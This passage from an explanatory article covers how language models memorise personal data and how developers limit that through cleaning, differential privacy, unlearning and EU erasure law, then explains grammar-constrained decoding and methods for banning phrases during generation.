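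Personal details are usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so the risk of mistaking a guess for memorisation depends on the type of detail. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) counts how many email addresses from the training data appear in a model's output by searching for the pattern of first name, last name and domain. Anyone who knows a person's full name and employer could guess such an address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes controlling for such cues in the prompt when measuring memorisation. But a blind guess at a random seven-digit phone number succeeds only once in ten million attempts, so even this short match is good evidence of memorisation.

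How widely the detail had already circulated also matters. Researchers call a string *k-eidetic memorised* if a model can reproduce it and it appears in at most *k* training examples, a definition that *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts. Low values of *k* are more worrying, since a detail that appears on one page is more likely to be private than one that appears on a thousand.

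Developers can also test for memorization by inserting an invented secret into the training data, such as a four-digit PIN, and later ranking all 10,000 possible PINs by the probability the model gives them. To calculate the secret's *exposure*, they divide the number of possibilities by its rank and take the base-2 logarithm. Exposure is 13.3 if the planted PIN ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th, which is about the average rank expected by chance.

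OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 are older than the models in current chatbots. Cooper and colleagues' method needs token probabilities and some knowledge of the training data. Vendors of closed models rarely provide both, so outsiders can't make the same measurements on the newest systems. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026) cites evidence that large commercial models can still reproduce training text almost word for word, but gives no rate for personal data.

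### Cleaning and deduplicating the training data

A model can't memorise a phone number that isn't in its training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, sets out the main steps for keeping personal data out in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Developers first exclude sites full of sensitive details, such as social networks used mainly by children. During collection, they search for and remove items with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers. Where feasible, they then replace other personal data with invented data or placeholders.

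Pattern searches are good at finding phone numbers such as "555-0142" but bad at finding descriptions that identify someone. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. A sentence about "the man in the black suit with the dog" identifies him without a name or number. Removing every such combination would also remove a great deal of ordinary writing. Developers can't delete all names either, because they want a model to know who the prime minister is.

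*Deduplication* removes repeated text. A program cuts documents into overlapping runs of words, looks for runs that occur more than once, and keeps one copy of each. This targets the passages most at risk of being memorised and reduces the computation needed for training. It works less well when a directory has been copied to 200 sites with different layouts, because the copies no longer match exactly. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a model may still memorise the remaining copy. Frequency predicts memorisation poorly in fine-tuning, so a company that deduplicates its customer records before fine-tuning can expect less protection.

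### Differentially private training

Cleaning depends on recognising personal data. *Differential privacy* avoids this by limiting the influence of every training example, whatever it contains. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training collections that differ in a single example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

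$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means adding or removing one example can hardly change the result. The other number, $\delta$, allows for a small probability that this limit fails. Developers set it far below one divided by the number of examples.

Suppose a model trained without Ben's web page would answer a prompt with his phone number once in ten million attempts. With $\varepsilon = 2$, adding the page can raise this to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus $\delta$. But this guarantee covers only one example and weakens quickly if the number is repeated. If the number appears in five examples, the exponent becomes 10 and the limit rises to about 0.2%, so developers still need to remove duplicates before training.

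The usual method changes how the program computes each update to the weights. For a batch of $B$ examples, it works out separately how each one would change the weights. This change is a long list of numbers called a *gradient*, $g_i$. The program then *clips* the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit $C$ down to that length. Finally it adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the size of the batch:

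$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how much one page can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed at all. With a limit of $C = 1$, a page whose gradient has length 8 keeps an eighth of its influence. The model still learns grammatical rules because thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction, while the noise stays the same size. The noise keeps the model from learning one person's phone number, but also from learning harmless, obscure facts such as a minor poet's birthplace. Larger batches reduce the relative noise but require more computation.

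For this reason the method makes models less accurate. Ippolito and colleagues called it the gold standard in 2022 but noted that it produced worse models and that no leading language model used it. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model trained this way from the start, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. In Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That may be acceptable for a narrow task on medical records, but hardly for a general chatbot.

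### Unlearning

Many requests for deletion arrive after training. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, the *forget set*, while it keeps what it learned from the rest, the *retain set*. Developers can do this exactly by retraining the model from scratch without the forget set. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that this often takes too much computation to repeat for each request.

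Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. One simple version reverses the usual training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set, so that the program minimises

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

The minus sign makes the chosen text less probable, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model also gets worse at unrelated tasks. If it is too small, the model may stop completing "Ben's number is" but still give the number when the question is worded differently.

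Testing only a model's answers can't show whether a fact has been deleted or has just become harder to elicit. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) cites several studies in which models appeared to forget but kept much of the information internally, and one in which a few corrective examples reversed the forgetting.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tested 12 major unlearning methods on programs that sort images into categories. After using each method to make a program forget a category, Jang tried to restore it from information in the program's intermediate layers. Most methods had high restoration rates because they changed the program's final choice of category but left the underlying features in place. Restoration rates were high even for programs retrained without the unwanted images if the retraining began from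 a pretrained version, because the programs inherited its features.

These results apply only partly to Ben's phone number. A program can probably rebuild a category such as "dog" from general knowledge of fur and ears, but nothing else in a language model would help it rebuild seven random digits. Jang's experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a truly deleted number would return. They are still a good reason to distrust unlearning methods that have only passed tests on a model's answers. The studies of DPO and offensive language found the same pattern in language models, where training changed the output but left the weights almost intact.

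The matched comparison from the previous tests could help check whether unlearning worked. If a passage from the forget set still scores far above similar unseen text, unlearning has failed. A low score is less conclusive. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may still have memorised a passage that scores low on one test.

### Teaching the model to decline

Developers can also leave a private fact in the model and train the model not to reveal it, using the same methods that teach it to refuse harmful requests. A supervised example might pair "What's Ben Carter's home number?" with an answer that declines and suggests contacting his employer. In a preference pair, the rejected answer should contain an invented number, because his real number would add the private fact to the training data again.

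This training takes few resources and can protect people the developers have never heard of. But the model has to use judgement, because no single rule fits every request. It should read back a number from the user's own contact list or give a hospital's switchboard number, but decline to find a stranger's home address. Strict training will make it refuse some harmless requests.

This protection can also weaken, as refusals of harmful requests did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. They did not test refusals to reveal personal data, but a company that fine-tunes a model should check afterwards that these refusals still work.

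### Facts that are not in the weights

A model can reveal personal facts that it never memorised. Suppose somebody pastes in a message in which Ben mentions finishing a night shift on the children's ward and hearing the cathedral bells from bed. A capable model can infer that he is probably a nurse or a doctor and lives in the city centre. It can do this even if its training data never mentions him, so removing data about him would not prevent the inference. The EDPB lists a model's reasoning ability as an additional risk to individuals for this kind of reason.

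The same applies to text that a chatbot reads while it answers. If it searches the web and finds Ben's number on a club's website, the number enters the prompt but isn't stored in the weights. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people may wrongly conclude from such an answer that the model contains their data. Whom they should ask for deletion depends on where the data is stored. If Ben's number is in a database that a customer of the vendor has connected to the chatbot, he has to ask that customer to delete it.

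*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), a CNIL draft since replaced by the 2026 guidance, made the user who supplied the personal data in the prompt responsible for inferences. Of the four remedies, only teaching the model to decline can affect inferred facts and search results, because it acts on the answer wherever the information came from. Redaction tools, which mask details in finished text, also work regardless of the source.

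### Erasure and suppression in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, but the regulation does not apply to anonymous information. So the first legal question is whether a model that has memorised personal data counts as anonymous.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not store personal data. The EDPB took a different view that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody extracts their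 personal data directly from the model and an insignificant likelihood that queries produce it, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This test demands strong evidence, because the opinion covers every person and an average of 0.74% does not show whether a particular person is in the memorised share. But a passage that would take $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce is hard to describe as obtainable by reasonable means, even if a statistical test shows that the model memorised it. The number of attempts is a better guide to the risk from queries than the share of memorised text, though somebody with the weights may have quicker ways to find the passage.

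The EDPB recognises that measures applied to outputs may reduce the risk from queries without reducing the risk of someone extracting personal data directly from the model. A filter can't make a model with public weights anonymous, because anyone can run the model without the filter. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing, though the authority should still consider what would happen if the model leaked. The draft guidelines on anonymisation add that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. They also warn developers against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify the people concerned.

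If a model is not anonymous, people can have rights over the model as well as the training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that erasure could then require removing the information from the model itself. The CNIL agrees in principle and regards retraining as the most effective response because it erases the data from the model. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters if the developer can show that they are effective and hard to circumvent, but it states that filters do not delete the data from the model.

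In one of its examples, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase all trace of them, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Developers can collect several requests and retrain once, but they normally have one month to respond, or three in complex cases. A filter can block the data from the model's output until the next training run.

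The CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general over filters that rely on a list of people who have objected. Such a list is itself sensitive, and unusual gaps in a chatbot's answers could reveal who is on it.

The EDPB's draft on web scraping gives similar advice for sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, that developers collected by accident. If this data appears in a model's output, developers should block it immediately, for example with a better filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. According to the draft, present techniques can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, but unlearning may replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. The EDPB took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026.

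Suppression is therefore an accepted substitute in some cases, but neither authority treats it as erasure. According to Opinion 28/2024, regulators can go further if a developer collected the data unlawfully. They can order the deletion of part of the training data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model.

Courts have not settled the matter. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports on a copyright case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI in Munich. The court treated memorised text as a lasting reproduction inside the model and held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons considers the reasoning important for data protection too and expects the EU's Court of Justice to make the final ruling.

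Enforcement has made little progress. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations connected with ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over generative AI.

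## Forcing output to follow a formal grammar

Developers can state a requirement about form, such as that the output be valid JSON, as a *formal grammar*, a finite set of rules that determines which strings of characters are valid. At each step, constrained decoding then removes every token that would make a valid result impossible.

### From grammar to token mask

Suppose a scheduling program asks a model whether Ben is late, and can only read the answer as a JSON object with one field. Two rules describe everything it accepts:

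```
answer ::= '{"late": ' value '}'
value  ::= 'true' | 'false'
```

The vertical bar means "or". Developers rarely write such rules by hand. They usually supply a *schema*, which lists the fields and the kinds of value each may hold, and a program called a *grammar engine* compiles the schema into rules.

While the model writes, the engine's *parser* tracks the text's current position in the grammar. The engine uses that position to compute the token mask, and the sampling program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Because *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, the softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero and scales up the others to add up to 1. The program draws a token, the parser moves forward, and the cycle repeats.

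At the start the model might give "Yes" the highest probability, but the mask allows only tokens that begin the object. When the text has reached `{"late": `, the step could look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 0.45 | allows | 0.75 |
| `"yes"` | 0.30 | forbids | 0 |
| `false` | 0.15 | allows | 0.25 |
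| `null` | 0.10 | forbids | 0 |

The two allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.60, so the program divides each token's probability by 0.60. After `true` or `false`, the mask allows only the closing brace, and after the brace, only the token that marks the end of the output.

Full JSON is harder because a list can contain another list, to any depth. Grammars whose rules can refer to themselves in this way are called *context-free*, and their parsers have to track which brackets are still open.

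### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

A grammar is made of symbols such as a brace or the word `true`, but a model's tokens reflect how often character sequences occur in ordinary text. A single token may contain `"}`, which closes a string and an object at once. In *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) define the mask in a way that covers such cases. Let $x$ be the text so far, $b(v)$ the characters that token $v$ would add, and $L(G)$ the set of all texts that the grammar accepts. Then

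$$M[v] = 1 \iff \text{there is some text } y \text{ such that } x \, b(v) \, y \in L(G)$$

The mask allows a token if at least one valid text begins with $x$, the text written so far, followed by that token. It allows the end token only if $x$ is already a valid text.

A token can also be smaller than a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `(bvand s t)`, a formula about binary numbers. After the model has written `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser has not yet received a complete operator name. But the *lexer*, a separate component that groups characters into symbols, has already narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. The next token may therefore start with "a", "l" or "o" but not with "x".

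A model's vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, and testing every one at every step would slow the model down badly. For most tokens, the current position in the grammar is enough to accept or reject them, so the engine described in *XGrammar* (2024) computes and stores those decisions in advance. During writing, it checks only the remaining tokens, such as `]]`, whose validity depends on how many lists are open. It runs these checks while the graphics processor computes the model's scores. Another engine, llguidance, arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch, so one forbidden character can rule out a whole branch.

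Compiling the grammar takes time too, which matters most for AI agents. An agent's request may list dozens of tools, each with its own schema, and the next request may list different ones. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated this by drawing tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar repeated, but with 100 tools per request, about 80% of the component parts did. Their engine therefore reuses stored parts. It also delays some of the compiling until the model reaches the point where it is needed.

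On a set of tool calls, XGrammar-2 compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. llguidance took about 250 microseconds per token with one tool-calling format and over 1,000 with another, adding roughly 0.25 to 1 second to a 1,000-token answer. In a complete serving system, XGrammar-2 stayed within 6% of unconstrained speed. Li and colleagues tested their own engine, so their comparisons with rivals deserve some caution. *WGRAMMAR* (2025), which presents a rival engine, also identifies compilation as a weak point of the original XGrammar and reports a 175-fold improvement.

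The way developers write a grammar can also affect its speed. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) compare two grammars that both accept every string of the letters "a" and "b". One adds a letter at a time. The other builds a string by joining any two shorter strings, so a long string has a huge number of derivations. Both grammars produce the same masks. But if a parser records every derivation, its work per token stays fixed with the first grammar and grows with the square of the text's length with the second.

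### What the guarantee covers

Alpay and Senturk give a short proof that every finished output is valid under the grammar if the engine computes its masks exactly. Each allowed token leaves a text that can still become valid, and the engine allows the end token only when the text is already valid.

The guarantee holds only if the model finishes its output. A JSON string can be any length, so a model may keep writing inside one until it reaches the system's length limit, leaving the object without its closing brace. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open models for answers in four formats. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. They don't explain the remaining 7.8%, but they capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and an answer cut off there would usually be invalid.

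The guarantee also doesn't cover truth or harmlessness. `{"late": true}` is valid even if Ben arrived early. A schema that asks for a message in free text will accept `{"message": "Ben, you idiot"}` or a message containing his phone number. Developers can restrict the field to a fixed list of replies, which blocks insults but also every other message not on the list, or use masks to ban particular words.

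English has no complete formal grammar, so this method can fix code and data formats but not a sentence such as "Their going to be late".

Even code can satisfy its grammar and still fail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, studied programs that refer to things that do not exist, such as a query for a column the database lacks. An ordinary grammar accepts any well-formed name where a column name belongs. In one test, a model could choose the column name freely, and all 90 queries it generated contained an invented column.

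Their remedy is to rebuild part of the grammar during writing. When the program declares a variable, the engine adds its name to a list, and wherever a name must follow, the mask allows only names on that list. The share of database queries that returned the expected result rose from 76% to 100%, but the system produced 10.6% to 17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar. The stronger guarantee is only that the names exist, so a query can still use a real column that has nothing to do with the question.

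If the grammar changes partway through a text, the engine may have to parse everything again under the new rules. Hua and colleagues avoid this by updating only the parts of the parser's records that a new rule affects, which made such updates about 11 times faster.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask depends on whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not on how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose the model gives the token *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* 0.4, and the grammar allows both. Without the mask, the model would reach a valid ending 10% of the time after *a* and 90% after *b*.

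| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

If the model wrote 100 texts without a mask and a program discarded the invalid ones, about 42 would remain, and 6 of those would begin with *a*. The true probability that a valid text begins with *a* is therefore 0.06/0.42, or about 14%. With masking, *a* still comes up 60% of the time because both tokens are allowed at the first step. The mask then forces the text into an ending to which the model gave a low probability.

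Özgü and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1, and the model assigns every five-digit binary string the same probability. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17. With masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because the model generates 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

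The distortion can reverse the meaning of a text. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts most of its probability on "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. Among the allowed words, "real" scores slightly higher than "major", so the model writes "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

To correct the distortion, the program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, reaches a valid ending:

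$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) \propto p(v \mid x) \cdot h(x, v)$$

In the table above, $h$ is 0.1 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*. Calculating $h$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and in practice there are far too many to add up.

### Two ways to correct the distortion

Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ with a small statistical model. For each grammar, they had the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded which were valid. They then trained the small model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. As the language model writes, the program adds the logarithm of this prediction to the score of each allowed token. The mask stays in place, so finished outputs are still valid.

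Özgü and colleagues tested the method on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They used *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The average divergence from the correct distribution was 0.165 with plain masking and 0.038 with the simpler of the method's two main versions. This version did better than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per text compared with 3.0, possibly because it produced fewer long, forced endings. An older method that learns from repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds and had a divergence of 0.351, although they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to limit computation.

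The evidence is narrow because it all comes from one model with 7 billion weights. In a further test with four database queries, plain masking was still the best method for one of the queries. A low divergence also means only that the output matches the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid texts, and those probabilities may be wrong.

Tuccio and colleagues instead change the model itself, using reinforcement learning with the mask switched on so that every answer it tries during training is valid. No human supplies correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model provides the reward, which is higher if the answer is likely given the input and if the input can be guessed from the answer. The second condition discourages vague answers that would fit almost any input.

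The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with scores from 0 to 1. Unlike greedy decoding, *beam search* keeps several partial texts and continues the best ones.

| Task | Greedy, before training | Beam search, before training | Greedy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into written sign-language glosses | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Sorting scientific abstracts by field | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
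| Finding names in news text | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

Across the three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, training improved on greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points. Beam search without training was still better at finding names, but it takes more computation each time the model runs. The results depended heavily on the balance of the reward. When the 8B model was rewarded only for answers from which the input could be guessed, its score for finding names fell to 0.597, well below the untrained model's.

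Both corrections are specific to one grammar. A company that always uses the same form only has to prepare them once, and fitting the small statistical model takes at most five minutes after the 1,000 texts are ready. An agent whose grammar changes with each request would have to repeat the preparation every time, so for now its output will usually stay distorted.

### Whether forced formats make answers worse

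Several studies since 2024 have found that models reason less well when they must answer in a format such as JSON. It was unclear whether the mask or the request for the format was responsible.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of the mask by giving models the same prompt with and without a mask. On problems in mathematics, science and logic, their six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely. Accuracy was 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask was added, so the request lowered accuracy more than the mask did. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. One likely reason is length, since 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and the most answers were lost where length changed most.

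Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and offer a proof that masking the final answer cannot hurt. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $t$. If the grammar permits $Y^*$, and the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

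Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability.

The proof is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose the correct answer is the valid text that begins with *b*. Masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, which is consistent with the proof, but raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.06 to 0.60. A perfect correction would have raised the correct answer's probability to 0.86. The proof shows only that masking is no worse than leaving the model alone, which is a low standard when so much of the model's output would be invalid.

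The proof also treats a correct answer in a broken format as wrong. That is reasonable when the output goes to a program that can't read broken JSON, but Lee and colleagues gave credit for such answers, and their masks covered the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. These differences could explain why they measured a small loss from masking when the proof allows none.

In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks helped most when they ruled out impossible answers as well as bad formatting. One task was to join the last letters of four names. A mask that allowed only four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the larger Qwen3.5-9B, even though each model's reasoning was the same with and without the mask. The largest gain from ruling out impossible answers was 17.4%. Forcing models to begin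 their reasoning with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results, and it made one model 6.6% less accurate on competition mathematics.

Accuracy falls most when the format leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems in several output modes. Requiring only valid JSON lowered accuracy by 9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the model had to answer by filling in the arguments of a function, it wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

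Newer models seem to lose less accuracy. Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost almost none when asked for a format, and none of those three lost accuracy on average with a JSON mask. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse with masks for other formats. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points with an XML mask, because it filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the solution. The same request without the mask lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points, so the mask was clearly the cause. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON.

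Developers can avoid most of the loss by letting the model reason before the format applies. In the open models, answering freely and then reformatting in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved accuracy in 43 but reduced it in 11. A second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model reason in ordinary text and applied the mask only to the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

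Loss of quality is harder to avoid in prose. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents, without using a mask to enforce it. An AI judge scored the writing 4 to 16 points lower, even with the formatting commands stripped out. Writing freely first and converting the text afterwards reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points. Hidden reasoning did not eliminate the loss and sometimes increased it.

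## Blocking banned phrases and copied passages during generation

The mask that enforces a format can also forbid particular words. An operator can give the sampling program a list of insults or phone numbers to block, even without a grammar that defines polite English.

### Banning single tokens

The simplest ban is a mask that forbids one token at every step. Banning the token for "idiot" with a leading space stops the model from writing "you idiot" in the usual way, but the vocabulary may hold other tokens for the same word, without the space or with a capital letter. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the banned-word code (*logits process*) therefore converts each word into tokens twice, with and without a leading space.

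A model can also assemble a banned word from smaller tokens. For example, "cat" with a leading space can be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at" (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. Models normally use the standard split, but banning the standard token leaves the smaller ones available.

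Many words are split into several tokens, which makes them harder to ban. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues consider a ban on "catatonic", which one tokeniser splits into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also block every other word that starts with that token. The program could instead forbid "atonic" only after "cat", but by then "cat" is already in the text and the model has to finish the word some other way.

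Blocking tokens in the middle of a word can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 school mathematics problems and blocked the two most probable tokens whenever a model was in the middle of a word. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families tested. Gemma-3-12B solved 1% of the problems under mid-word blocking but 81% when they blocked tokens only at the start of words, even though blocking there pushed it further from its most probable choices.

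So a ban should act at the start of a word, before the program knows which word is coming. But banning every possible start to be safe can also block common words, as *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, models played an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. The program banned any token that could begin a forbidden word or that started with one. When a card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, because "per" means "for" and "la" means "the".

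### Waiting for the whole phrase

The sampler that Paech and colleagues built lets the model write freely and checks the text after every token. When a complete banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token and lowers that token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The *ban strength* $s$ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. The program then draws again, considering only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest probability. If it draws the same token again, it keeps the phrase, because otherwise it could loop forever.

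Because the program looks at finished text, it can check where words begin and end, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation". It can also search for patterns with variable parts. In one test it removed every "It's not X, it's Y" sentence from a small model's output.

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". If the cut-off is a tenth of the highest probability, "Mural" is excluded and the user gets an essay on tapestry. A strength of 0.5 would lower "Tapestry" to about a fiftieth of the probability of "Mural", so "Tapestry" would be excluded instead and the essay would probably begin with murals.

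### Comparison with token bans and fine-tuning

Paech and colleagues use *slop* to mean wording that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Gemma-3-12B used the name Elara in its stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The researchers compiled lists of 2,000 to 8,000 such words and phrases and compared four ways to suppress them, using 1,000 pieces of creative writing for each condition. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100, and the unmodified Gemma scored 67.8.

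The sampler removed every listed phrase, and its writing scored higher than the unmodified model's. Token bans did far worse. With 8,000 phrases banned, the score fell to 28, and the text was repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

The other two methods were forms of fine-tuning. One was DPO, the preference method described earlier. The other, *final token preference optimisation* (FTPO), trains on a single token at a time. Each example contains a story up to the point where a banned phrase began, the token that began it ("Elara"), and several acceptable alternatives ("Nadia", "Freya"). If $\Delta$ is an alternative's score minus the banned token's score, the main part of the loss for that alternative is

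$$w \, \log\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta}\right)$$

where $m$ is the lead that the trainers want. The weight $w$ shrinks to zero as the lead reaches $m$, so training stops pushing once the alternative is safely ahead. Two further penalties keep the scores close to the original model's, strictly for unrelated tokens and more loosely for the ones in the example.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Share removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
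|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the limit on the lead, FTPO removed 98% of the phrases, but writing quality dropped to 20 and the model began repeating single words.

DPO's quality scores in the table are poor partly because it was run with $\beta$ = 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases, DPO with $\beta$ = 1 lowered quality by less than 1% but removed only 75% of the phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO was still better, though by a smaller margin than in the table. FTPO was also less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed 66%. All the quality scores come from AI judges, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with human readers.

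The sampler is much slower than normal generation because each time it returns to an earlier token, it discards the text written since. Banning 1,000 phrases reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 69%, and banning 8,000 reduced it by 96%. With 8,000 phrases, a text that normally takes ten seconds would take about four minutes. A fine-tuned model needs no backtracking and runs at normal speed.

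### From clichés to insults

Paech and colleagues leave offensive text to future work, but some of their results should apply to it. Their lists contained phrases the model overused, so the program had to backtrack constantly. A well-trained chatbot rarely begins an insult, so a list of slurs would slow generation much less. Checking for whole words would also avoid the damage that token bans cause.

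A banned insult is harder to replace well than a banned name. Almost any name can replace "Elara", but if the model has written "Ben, you're late, you idiot", the program removes only "idiot" and resumes after "Ben, you're late, you". Banning more insults doesn't change that hostile start.

Partial bans are also riskier. With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary writing but allowed them when a user explicitly asked for them. That suits clichés, and it would let the model explain a slur in a novel to a student. But it would also let the model write a message calling someone the same slur, because the ban's effect depends only on the token's probability, which is high in both cases. An operator who wants to block slurs entirely needs a strength close to 1, which also prevents the explanation.

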